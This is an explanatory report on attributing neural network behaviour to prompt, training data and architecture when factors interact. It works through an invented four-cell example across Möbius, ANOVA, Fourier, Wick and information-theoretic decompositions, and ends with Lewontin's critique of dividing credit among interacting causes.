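# Interaction-aware attribution: tracing a neural network's behaviour to its data, architecture and prompt

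## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour, and when do contributions interact?

Attribution in machine learning means dividing responsibility for a model's behaviour among the things that led to it. The models here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm goes through a set of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on text, and it continues the prompt a user types. When it gives a bad answer, its developers want to know whether to look at a sentence in the prompt, some documents in the training data, or a component of the network.

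Three largely separate research communities grew up around the model's input, its training data and its internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these subjects feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, and argue that they share most of their techniques. A *factor* here is anything whose contribution someone wants to measure, whether a phrase in the prompt, a training example, a part of the network or the choice of network design.

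Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Most attribution methods give each factor a single score, and readers tend to add these scores up. This is safe when the factors act independently, but when they interact, effects measured one at a time don't add up to their combined effect.

### From a behaviour to a number

To attribute a behaviour, we first have to express it as a single number, the *behaviour score*. For a classifier, this is usually a logit, the raw score a network gives to a class before converting its scores into probabilities. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) scored their image classifiers by a margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the incorrect ones. They had considered a simpler score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but rejected it because it discards the model's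 confidence and is poorly suited to the linear fit they planned.

Generated text is harder to score. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's answer to the full prompt, alters the prompt, and measures how probable that same answer is under the altered prompt. The measure is negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). It shows how likely the model is to repeat its original answer, but not what it would write instead. To study a type of behaviour rather than one particular answer, a researcher can sample many answers and count how often the behaviour occurs.

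### Taking factors away

The standard way to measure a factor's contribution is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing the factor and measuring how the behaviour score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods all use this idea, but differ in how they remove an input feature, which behaviour they track and how they summarise the results. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

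Ablations need a record, and the *value function* provides it. Write f(S) for the behaviour score when only the factors in the set S are present. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, illustrate it with the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If S contains words 1, 2, 5 and 6, then f(S) is the model's score after a placeholder, the mask token, has taken the place of "truly" and "elevated". (Some papers index the function by the factors they remove rather than those they keep, which changes the notation and nothing else.)

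The compute an ablation requires, and what it tests, vary greatly with the kind of factor. To ablate part of a prompt, the experimenter masks or deletes words, sentences or whole documents and runs the model again. To ablate a network component, the experimenter runs the same prompt and alters part of the computation. Components can be defined at any scale. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) used 2,306 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) as components in one image classifier and 82,944 rows of weight matrices in another. In a language model, the usual choice is the attention head, a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another.

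Ablating training examples takes the most computation, because an example's influence spreads through the network's weights and the direct way to remove it is to train again without it. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Even with a very fast routine that trained 40,000 models a day on an eight-GPU machine, this represents about a week of that machine's time. Retraining a frontier language model anything like that many times is not feasible. Training also involves chance, such as the random starting weights, so the same half of the data yields a somewhat different model each time, and f(S) becomes a random quantity that one has to average over training runs. Ablating data therefore shows what a training procedure tends to produce, while ablating a prompt or a component shows how one particular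 network behaves.

### Absent compared with what?

Removing a factor always means replacing it with something else, called the *baseline*. For inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all-zero values, the population average, samples from the training data, and tailored substitutes such as a blurred image or a paraphrase. It also distinguishes two ways to sample a missing feature, either from a fixed reference distribution or from the values that plausibly accompany the remaining features. The two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent, so they differ for words in a sentence.

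The methods for ablating a component inside a network are different. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists setting the component's output to zero, to its average, to its value on some other input, or to the constant that does the least damage to the model, as well as adding random noise to the input. Setting the output to zero is popular but arbitrary, since there is no reason zero should be a neutral state for a component. Shah and colleagues warn that "Ablation is not removal", because the component stays in the network and the rest of the computation receives values that may never have occurred in training.

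The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Suppose a function multiplies its two inputs, which are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. If the baseline is zero for both, restoring either input alone leaves the output at 0, and the whole 6 belongs to the combination. If the baseline is one for both, the output starts at 1. Restoring the first input alone adds 1, restoring the second alone adds 2, and restoring both adds 5, so the combination accounts for only 2. Both answers are valid. The baseline can even determine which attribution method looks best. A common test blanks out the pixels an attribution ranks highest and measures the change in output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, changing the filler for the blanked pixels changes which method is optimal. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. That seems right, and it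 applies to interactions at least as much as to single scores.

### Two meanings of "architecture"

In studies of how architecture contributes to behaviour, "architecture" can mean either the parts of a trained network or the network's design. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, use "different parts of the architecture" to mean attention heads inside one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues count the architecture, along with the starting weights and the optimiser, as part of the learning algorithm, which they hold fixed while they vary the data. In this report, the word means the design, including the kind of network, its number of layers and its size.

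It is safer to call the parts of a network *components* and its design the *choice of architecture*. An experimenter can quickly knock out a component, but can't remove a design, because every network has some depth and size. The experimenter can only train a second network with a different design and compare the two.

Comparing two networks cannot separate the effects of design and training data when both differ. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the analysis showed that "not" and "bad" together raised the score. A convolutional network, an older design, rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its strongest word pairs were mostly negative ones such as "movie bad". The transformer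 had already learned from a large body of other text, while the convolutional network had started from scratch, so the different ratings could come from the design, the training data or both.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer suspects that two factors contribute to a language model's behaviour. Factor A is a set of documents used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Factor B is an instruction in the prompt. The developer prepares one model with A and one without, runs each with and without B, and measures the percentage of answers that show the behaviour. The numbers in this example are invented.

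| | Without B (no instruction) | With B (instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Without A (no documents) | 10% | 40% |
| With A (documents) | 20% | 80% |

Starting from neither factor, the documents alone add 10 percentage points and the instruction alone adds 30. If the two acted independently, both together would add 40 points and the rate would be 50%. It is 80%, a joint gain of 70. The missing 30 points appear only when the documents and the instruction are both there, and they are the interaction:

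f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 80 − 20 − 40 + 10 = 30

The same table gives different figures if a developer starts with both factors and removes one at a time. Removing the documents lowers the result by 40 points, and removing the instruction lowers it by 60. These losses sum to 100, although there were only 70 points to explain. The 30 shared points are counted twice here, whereas they are missed when each factor is added on its own. How to divide them fairly is a separate problem, and the best-known proposal is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The size of the interaction also depends on measuring in percentage points, and the same four cells can lead to a different conclusion on another scale.

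### Synergy and redundancy

Factors show *synergy* when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, as in the table, and *redundancy* when it is smaller.

Negation is the standard example of words that work as a unit. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that a sentiment classifier needs fixing if it shows no interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" that it modifies. When a classifier scores a review for negative sentiment, "good" alone lowers the score and "not" alone does little, but "not good" raises it, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Kang and colleagues give a longer example, "Her acting never fails to impress", in which masking "never" flips the classification from positive to negative. Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", though neither word is positive by itself.

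MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris illustrate redundancy with a classifier that detects whether a sentence is in French. If any single word of a long French sentence is swapped for an English one, the classifier still reports French with high confidence, but if every word is replaced, it no longer does. Someone who ablated words one at a time would therefore conclude that no word in the sentence matters. This counts as redundancy because the separate gains add up to more than the joint gain. For example, if either half of the sentence alone raises the probability of "French" from 0 to 95%, and both together raise it to 99%, the separate gains sum to 190 percentage points while the joint gain is 99.

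The labels "synergy" and "redundancy" can depend on which output is scored. If "not good" is scored for positive sentiment instead of negative, the interaction computed from the same four measurements changes sign, and the two words are labelled redundant even though neither duplicates the other. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object more generally to reading a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, partly because the same pair can be synergistic in one context and redundant in another. It is worth checking the individual measurements before trusting either label.

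MacLeod and colleagues warn: "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" They suggest ablating a group of factors together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of the single ablations, which takes little compute. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but doesn't locate it, while a match means either that there is none or that several cancel. Purely additive scores can still do surprisingly well. Ilyas and colleagues used only a weighted sum over the training images to predict the average outputs of models trained on fresh random subsets, with a correlation above 0.99. This result means that a claimed interaction needs evidence beyond plausibility, although a particular pair could still interact strongly, since one pair hardly moves the average.

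### Why gradients miss interactions

Ablation is slow, so many methods use derivatives instead. The *gradient* of the behaviour score lists how fast the score changes when each factor changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives, which measure how the rate for one factor changes as another factor changes.

A first-order method uses only the gradient. If g₁ and g₂ are the rates for two factors, and the factors shift by d₁ and d₂, the predicted change is g₁d₁ + g₂d₂. No term contains both shifts, so the predicted joint effect is the sum of the separate effects even if the factors interact. An interaction first appears in the second-order term H₁₂d₁d₂, where H₁₂ is the Hessian entry for the pair. This Hessian is taken with respect to the factors, whereas influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining,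 use a Hessian with respect to the network's weights. Their standard estimate for removing two examples is still the sum of the two single estimates.

The Hessian can also miss interactions. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Janizek and colleagues point out that such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, if each input is either 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) gives 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The inputs interact, but the Hessian is zero at all four settings. Janizek and colleagues address this by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation and adding up second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input.

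### The number of possible interactions

Each factor is either present or absent, so n factors have 2ⁿ combinations, and a complete value function has an entry for each one. Every subset of two or more factors could also have its own interaction. Two factors have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have about a million. Kang and colleagues place the limit of earlier interaction methods at roughly twenty factors. A prompt of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ combinations. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the number of combinations has more than 15,000 digits, and each entry would need its own training run.

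Considering only pairs of factors would make the problem manageable, since 100 factors have only 4,950 pairs, but it can miss an interaction entirely. Aghilar and colleagues use the example of three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If we replace absent inputs with coin flips, knowing any one or two inputs leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, while knowing all three determines it. Some standard indices give every pair a score of zero, and others give each pair plus or minus one quarter, which is leftover credit from the triple. They built this example as a worst case and do not claim that all data behave this way.

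Any practical method therefore has to assume some structure in the interactions. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few factors. For training data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead assumes that the whole table of outcomes has a compact mathematical description, which allows interactions among many examples at once. Its proof covers reasoning tasks in which groups of training examples complement or duplicate one another, and its reported comparison with other methods uses a controlled task of this kind. The paper therefore doesn't establish how well the assumption works for ordinary training sets.

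## How are additive and interaction effects defined and separated?

In the developer's invented four-cell table, the behaviour appeared in 10% of answers with neither factor, 20% with the fine-tuning documents alone, 40% with the instruction alone and 80% with both. The interaction was therefore 30 percentage points. From the same four cells, one can also correctly calculate that the interaction is 43% of the effect, that it is 8%, or that there is none. The results differ because the size of an interaction depends on the starting point and scale of the measurement, so a claim about one is hard to interpret without knowing both.

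### Counting up from nothing

The most direct definition starts with every factor absent and adds factors in. Each set of factors gets whatever part of its score the smaller sets inside it have not already accounted for:

m(S) = f(S) − (the sum of m(T) over every smaller set T inside S)

Without the recursion, this is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), summed over all T contained in S,

where |S| is the number of factors in S. These are the *Möbius coefficients*. Jiang (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, points out that they are the same thing as the Harsanyi dividend in game theory, the surplus a coalition creates beyond what its sub-coalitions create.

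In the table, the empty set gets 10 points, the documents 10, the instruction 30, and the interaction between the two 30. These add up to the full 80. Adding both factors gains 70 points, and 30 of those, or 43%, occur only when both are present.

A Möbius coefficient describes what happens when all the other factors are absent, so with three factors, the coefficient for a pair covers only the case where the third is missing. Redundant factors also produce many nonzero coefficients. Suppose a model answers correctly if at least one of three documents is in its prompt. Each document alone then gets +1, each pair gets −1 to cancel the double counting, and the triple gets +1 because the pairs subtract too much. With ten such documents, the same simple rule produces 1,023 nonzero coefficients, all of them +1 or −1. A long list of Möbius interactions is therefore weak evidence that a model is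 doing something complicated.

### Measuring around the average

The *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance, applied to a function) starts from the average over all combinations instead. It expresses f as the sum of a constant, a function of each single factor, a function of each pair, and so on. Each term contains only what the terms with fewer factors cannot express. Wassily Hoeffding gave the classical version, for independent factors, in 1948.

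The average of the four cells is 37.5. The documents raise the rate by 10 points without the instruction and by 40 with it, so their main effect is 25 points, or 12.5 either side of the average. The instruction adds 30 points without the documents and 60 with them, a main effect of 45, or 22.5 either side. The cells still don't quite come out right, and the correction they need is the interaction. It is +7.5 where both factors are present or both absent, and −7.5 where only one is present. For the cell with both factors and the cell with the documents alone:

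80 = 37.5 + 12.5 + 22.5 + 7.5

20 = 37.5 + 12.5 − 22.5 − 7.5

When every factor is either on or off and all combinations count equally, this is also the Fourier transform of the value function. Butler and colleagues write the *Fourier coefficient* of a set T as

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over all sets S,

where |S∩T| counts the factors that S and T share. The sign convention can mislead. A factor that is present contributes a minus sign, so the documents come out at −12.5 and the instruction at −22.5, although both raise the rate. The pair stays at +7.5.

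The pieces are uncorrelated across the four cells, so their squares add up to the total variance, 156.25 + 506.25 + 56.25 = 718.75. The interaction accounts for 56.25 of this, or about 8%.

The interaction's share drops from 43% to 8% because ANOVA uses a different baseline and squares the terms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for independent factors, the ANOVA pieces are Harsanyi dividends of a value function that averages over an absent factor instead of switching it off. For the cell with both factors present, this function equals 37.5 with nothing fixed, 50 with documents present, 60 with the instruction present and 80 with both. Its Möbius coefficients are 12.5 for documents, 22.5 for the instruction and 7.5 for the interaction, so the interaction makes up 18% of the 42.5-point gain. The change of baseline therefore lowers the share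 from 43% to 18%, and squaring lowers it to 8% because it shrinks small terms relative to large ones.

The 43% is the right figure for explaining why the rate jumped from 10% to 80%, while the 8% is the right one for judging how well an additive score would predict the rate over random settings of the two factors. The best additive prediction reaches an R² of 0.92 here, and Butler and colleagues define faithfulness as R² over all such combinations.

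The two views drift further apart as the number of factors grows. Take a behaviour that appears only when ten particular sentences are all in the prompt. From the empty baseline the picture is very clean, with a single Möbius coefficient of 1 on the set of ten. Around the average, the behaviour occurs in one combination out of 1,024, and every Fourier coefficient, including the one for all ten sentences, has size 1/1,024. A search for large Fourier coefficients would have little to find, yet a rare trigger of this kind may be exactly what a safety evaluation is after. (The Fourier form has its own advantages, one being that measurement noise does less damage to it.)

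### Changing the scale

So far the behaviour score has been a percentage. Nothing forces that choice, and the interaction depends on it.

| Scale | Neither | Documents | Instruction | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (%) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | +30 |
| Log of the rate | 2.303 | 2.996 | 3.689 | 4.382 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.197 | −1.386 | −0.405 | 1.386 | +0.98 |
| Log of the share (%) of answers without the behaviour | 4.500 | 4.382 | 4.094 | 2.996 | −0.98 |

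The interaction disappears on the log scale, because the documents double the rate and the instruction quadruples it, whether or not the other is present. Two factors that each multiply the rate by a fixed amount look synergistic when their effects are added in percentage points.

The log-odds scale uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. The documents multiply the odds by 2.25 without the instruction and by 6 with it, so an interaction remains on this scale.

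The last row is probably the most awkward in practice. Suppose a colleague counts the answers that *don't* show the behaviour. Their share falls from 90% to 80% with the documents alone and to 60% with the instruction alone. If the two reductions multiplied, about 53% of answers would not show the behaviour with both factors present, but the actual figure is 20%. So two people can take logarithms of the same data and disagree about whether any interaction exists, because one counts the answers that show the behaviour and the other counts those that don't. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping the two outcomes only flips the sign.

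Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) study a continuous version of the puzzle in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. The product X₁X₂ is a standard example of an interaction, but its logarithm, log X₁ + log X₂, is purely additive. They blended the two outputs in varying proportions and decomposed the result. The interaction was zero for the pure logarithm. Mixing in any amount of the product introduced an interaction, which kept the same shape and grew as the product's share increased.

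Some interactions remain under every such change of scale. If the documents raised the rate without the instruction and lowered it with the instruction, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores could make the two factors additive, because an additive factor always shifts the score in the same direction. These crossover interactions are the safest to report without naming a scale. For other interactions, the right scale depends on the purpose. If the developer cares about how many bad answers users will see, percentage points are the right unit, and the 30 points represent real bad answers even if a multiplicative rule explains them.

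### Factors that vary continuously

Some factors vary by degree, such as the number of documents in a fine-tuning set or the activation of a neuron. The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y, measures the local interaction between two such factors and is the Hessian entry for the pair.

The four-cell difference in the table, f(both) − f(x only) − f(y only) + f(neither), equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle whose corners are the four cells. Suppose the developer can vary the documents by an amount a and the strength of the instruction by b, each between 0 and 1, and the rate is 10(1 + a)(1 + 3b). This formula reproduces all four cells. Its mixed derivative is 30 everywhere, so the integral over the unit square is also 30, which matches the four-cell difference.

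The derivative also shows where scale-dependence comes from. If g is a change of scale, the mixed derivative of the rescaled score g(f) is

g′(f) · ∂²f/∂a∂b + g″(f) · (∂f/∂a)(∂f/∂b).

The second term does not include the interaction on the original scale. It is nonzero whenever the new scale is curved and both factors have some effect. For the logarithm, g″ is negative, and in this example the second term exactly cancels the first.

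A mixed derivative at a single point can still misrepresent the interaction over larger changes. Jiang expands a smooth model as a Taylor series around the baseline and shows that a pair's Möbius coefficient is the sum of all terms that contain both factors and no other factors. The mixed second derivative determines only the lowest-order term. For f = x²y² with a baseline of zero, this derivative is 0 at the baseline, but changing both inputs to 1 raises the output to 1, while changing either one alone leaves it at 0.

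### Interaction at one input and on average

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) uses random draws from a reference distribution as the baseline, such as the words at the same position in other texts. It extends two classical tools for products of random variables to arbitrary functions.

Their *generalized Wick decomposition* explains the output at one particular input. For a function of two inputs, evaluated at (x₀, y₀), the interaction term is

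f(x₀, y₀) − E[f(x₀, Y)] − E[f(X, y₀)] + 2E[f(X, Y) drawn separately] − E[f(X, Y) drawn together],

where E is the average over the reference distribution. "Drawn together" means taking both values from the same example, and "drawn separately" means taking them from unrelated examples.

MacLeod and colleagues work this out for f(x, y) = xy, where the expression simplifies to

(x₀ − E[X])(y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y).

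The interaction term is the product of the two inputs' deviations from their averages, minus the average value of that product, which is the covariance. In the earlier example, the inputs are 2 and 3 and their product is 6. If both inputs average 1 in the reference data and their covariance is 0.5, the average product is 1.5. The first input contributes 1 on its own, the second contributes 2, and the interaction contributes 1 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. These contributions and the average product add up to 6. If the covariance were zero, the interaction would be 2, the same as with a fixed baseline of 1 for both inputs.

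Averaging this interaction term over the reference distribution doesn't give a typical strength. The average is always zero, because positive and negative values cancel by construction. For the average case, the paper uses the *generalized cumulant decomposition*, whose two-factor interaction term is

K(X, Y) = E[f drawn together] − E[f drawn separately].

MacLeod and colleagues call this the generalized covariance. When f is a product, it is the ordinary covariance, which is 0.5 in the example. With more factors, the decomposition has one term for each way of dividing them into groups, so three factors give five terms and four give fifteen.

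K depends on how the factors occur together as well as on how they interact, so it isn't the average size of an interaction. If the factors are independent, drawing them together is the same as drawing them separately, and K is zero for *every* function, however strongly the inputs interact. In the developer's table, with all four combinations equally common, K is zero even though the interaction at each cell is plus or minus 7.5. Suppose instead that the documents and the instruction tend to go together in real use, so that 40% of cases have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the documents and 10% have only the instruction. The average rate is then 42%, against 37.5% if they occurred independently, and K is 4.5 points. K is useful because it gives the extra bad behaviour caused by the two factors tending to occur together, but the variance of the interaction term is a better summary of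 how much they interact inside the model.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest using the version at one input to measure interactions on data that people have checked thoroughly, then watching for new interactions in deployment as a warning that the model is producing its answers in an unfamiliar way. They also interpret an earlier experiment on backup attention heads, which take over a task when other heads stop doing it, as showing a large generalized covariance.

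Taking the mixed derivative of the two-input Wick term gives back the mixed derivative of f itself, because every other piece depends on at most one input. (The paper's general rule for first derivatives seems to contain a slip: for f(x) = x it equates 1 with 0. Removing the differentiated input from the set on the right-hand side repairs it.)

### Moving effects between orders

People often fit a model with main effects and pairwise terms, then interpret the fitted terms directly. Lengerich and colleagues show that this can be very misleading, because one can shift any amount between a pairwise term and a main effect without changing any prediction. For example, the Möbius and ANOVA versions of the developer's table reproduce the same four cells with different terms.

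Their remedy is to *purify* each interaction, keeping only the variation that no smaller set of factors can express. The algorithm subtracts the mean of each row and column from the interaction's table of values and adds it to the matching main effect. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, then moves the means of the main effects into the constant.

In the Möbius version, the interaction table holds 30 in the cell with both factors and 0 elsewhere. The row with documents averages 15, so 15 moves into the main effect of the documents, leaving 15 and −15 in that row. The columns now average 7.5 and −7.5, which move into the main effect of the instruction. This leaves a pattern of plus and minus 7.5 in the interaction table, and centring the main effects then gives the functional ANOVA. With equal weights, one pass through the rows and columns is enough.

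Purifying can overturn familiar distinctions between kinds of interaction. Lengerich and colleagues consider two switches joined by AND (both must be on) or by OR (one is enough). Both reduce to the same main effects plus a quarter of an XOR pattern ("exactly one is on"), which differs only in sign. They use this to reinterpret a study that was pessimistic about whether random forests, which combine many decision trees, can learn interactions between genetic variants. The study had simulated several types of data, including "interaction only" and "synergistic". After purification, the interaction was the same size in all four types that had one, while the main effects were three times as large in the "synergistic" data as in the "interaction only" data. The forests had done better where the main effects were stronger, which is little evidence of how they handle interactions.

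In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which was attributed to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

### When the factors are correlated

The averages in a functional ANOVA need weights. Equal weights suit an experiment in which the developer sets both factors, but not a record of real use, where some combinations are common and others rare. In the earlier uneven mix, for example, 40% of cases have both factors, 40% have neither and 10% have each factor alone.

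The usual formula for independent factors computes the interaction from conditional averages. In this mix, answers show the behaviour 68% of the time when the documents are present and 16% when they are absent. The gap has grown from 25 points to 52 because the instruction usually appears with the documents, so its effect is counted too. The instruction's gap grows to 60 points for the same reason. In the cell with both factors, the interaction is then 80 − 68 − 72 + 42 = −18. The pair now looks redundant, although the model hasn't changed and the pair is still synergistic in percentage points.

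Giles Hooker's 2007 formulation deals with this by changing the requirement. As Ferrere and colleagues set it out, each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own factors, but pieces on different factors may be correlated with each other. Because this mix is symmetric, the main effects stay at 12.5 and 22.5 either side of the average. The interaction becomes +3 in the two common cells and −12 in the two rare ones. The rare cells get values larger in size because the interaction's pattern of plus and minus signs has to be divided by how often each cell occurs for every row and column to average zero. Ferrere and colleagues base their general solution on the same division by probabilities.

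The interaction is now 3.5% of the variance. Another 33% comes from the covariance between the two main effects, and the decomposition offers no way to assign it to the documents, the instruction or their interaction. This is one way correlated factors make the split non-unique. Another is that every choice of weights gives a different answer. Lengerich and colleagues argue for weights that follow the true data distribution but admit that it is seldom known. In their experiments, the choice of weights sometimes changed the purified effects dramatically.

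When the factors are perfectly correlated, the decomposition is no longer unique. If the documents and the instruction only ever appear together, the data contain only the 10% and 80% cases, and one can credit the 70-point difference to either factor or to the pair. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique decomposition exists if no group of factors fully determines another (leaving aside groups that contain each other) and the statistical dependence between groups isn't degenerate. They state the second condition through a matrix of the strongest correlations that functions of different groups can reach. For their explicit solution, Ferrere and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every combination of values has a probability density above some fixed minimum.

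Natural text is far from meeting that assumption because most combinations of words never occur. Masking words at random avoids this problem, since the experimenter decides how often each combination appears, but it produces inputs that nobody would write. Ferrere and colleagues report that main effects and pairwise interactions often capture most of the variance in a model's output. Their experiments used tabular data, so they are only weak evidence that the same is true of language models.

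### Information instead of effects

A separate tradition uses the words "synergy" and "redundancy" for something else. It asks how much one learns about an outcome from observing the factors, and leaves aside how much the factors change it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the framework, called *partial information decomposition*. Its basic quantity is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about a target from knowing a source, in bits. For two sources, they split the total into four parts:

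total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic

Information is redundant if either source alone supplies it, and synergistic if only the two together do. If the target is the XOR of two coin flips, neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. If both sources are copies of a one-bit target, the whole bit is redundant.

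Partial information decomposition reflects correlations among the sources as well as what the model does with them, so it can find redundancy where the interaction effect is zero. Suppose two sentences in a prompt always state the same fact, and the model reads only the first. Both sentences provide the same information about the output, so that information is fully redundant. But deleting the second sentence does not change the output, whether or not the first is present, so the interaction effect is zero. Unlike interaction effects, partial information decomposition does not depend on the output's scale, because mutual information stays the same when the output's values are relabelled or stretched.

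An older measure, interaction information, subtracts the two single-source amounts from the total. Williams and Beer show that this equals synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. In one of their examples, which has three equally likely outcomes, the sources carry 1/3 of a bit of synergy and about 0.58 bits of redundancy. Interaction information is then about −0.25 bits, and a reader couldn't tell from that value alone that there was any synergy.

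Separating redundancy from synergy requires another definition, because there are four unknown parts but only three measurable quantities (the information from each source alone and from both together). In the developer's table, with all four combinations equally common, the documents alone carry 0.049 bits about whether an answer shows the behaviour, the instruction alone carries 0.164, and both together carry 0.233. If no part may be negative, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.049 bits, and synergy rises with it from 9% to 30% of the total. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome, the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources provide about it, and then averaging. Here that rule gives the maximum redundancy, 0.049 bits, so all the information in the documents counts as redundant with the instruction, even though the two were varied independently.

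Critics soon attacked this feature of the Williams and Beer measure with a simpler case, the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Intuitively, each coin provides information only about its own result, so the two share none. The measure still gives a full bit of redundancy, because each coin provides one bit about every outcome. Critics objected that the measure depends on whether the sources provide the same amount of information, not on whether they provide the same information. To exclude such results, Harder and colleagues proposed an identity property, which requires the redundancy in a two-bit copy to equal the mutual information between the sources, here zero.

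*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains why this didn't settle the matter. The target has four outcomes, which one could just as well label A, B, C and D. The probabilities then don't show that the target consists of two separate coins, so the intuition that nothing is shared rests on knowledge of the mechanism. Some researchers conclude that we should drop the identity property, while others would rather drop the principle that labels don't matter.

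*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's original axioms, keep every part nonnegative and have the identity property. The counterexample uses three bits, the third being the XOR of the first two, and the target is all three together. Any two bits are independent, so no pair shares information. But each bit can be recovered from the other two, so the first bit has one bit of redundancy with the remaining pair, and the same holds for the second and third. These redundancies add up to three bits, but the target contains only two, so some other part has to be negative.

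Starting from a concept other than redundancy doesn't help much. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) restates the identity property and a chain rule for targets in terms of other quantities, and the same incompatibilities arise. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among them. A report of the synergy in bits between two parts of a prompt therefore needs to name the measure used, much as a report of an interaction effect needs to state its scale and baseline.

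## Can credit be divided among causes that interact?

In the developer's invented example, the behaviour appears in 10% of answers with neither factor, 20% with the fine-tuning documents alone, 40% with the instruction alone and 80% with both. The developer might ask how much of the 70-point rise was due to the documents. Geneticists and philosophers argued earlier over a similar question, how far human traits come from genes and how far from environment. Some of them concluded that such a question has no answer when the causes interact.

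### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin, a population geneticist, thought it equally senseless to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

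Scientists usually avoid this problem by dividing up variation instead. They ask how much of the difference in height across a population is associated with genetic differences, and they call the genetic share of the variance *heritability*. The same kind of calculation attributed 8% of the variance in the developer's table to the interaction. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on the population studied.

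This dependence is strong in the developer's table. When all four cells are equally common, the documents account for 22% of the variance and the instruction for 70%. If 95% of prompts contain the instruction and half the answers still come from the model with the documents, the documents' share rises to 78%, while the instruction's falls to 20% and the interaction's to 2%, although none of the four rates has changed. If every prompt contained the instruction, the instruction's share would be zero, but deleting it would still cut the rate in the model with the documents from 80% to 20%.

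Lewontin's practical worry was that people take high heritability to mean that changing the environment would achieve little. But a trait with a heritability of 100% can still respond to a simple environmental change, as treatable inherited disorders of metabolism show.

Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total, although people tend to assume it must reduce it. The developer's table is an example. With equally common cells, the total variance is 718.75. If the developer gives every model the documents, only the rates of 20% and 80% remain, and the variance rises to 900. Results like this led Lewontin to write that "the appearance of the separation of causes is a pure illusion".

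He wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction* instead, which lists the trait that each genotype would develop in each environment. He made an exception for causes that add, because each then has the same effect regardless of the other. But he rejected the usual reasons for assuming additivity. He considered the belief that main effects generally dominate mere prejudice. Finding a small interaction in one population doesn't justify the assumption either, because a narrow range of conditions can hide a large one, as in the 2% example above. In data on fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, he found that the survival curves of different genotypes often crossed.

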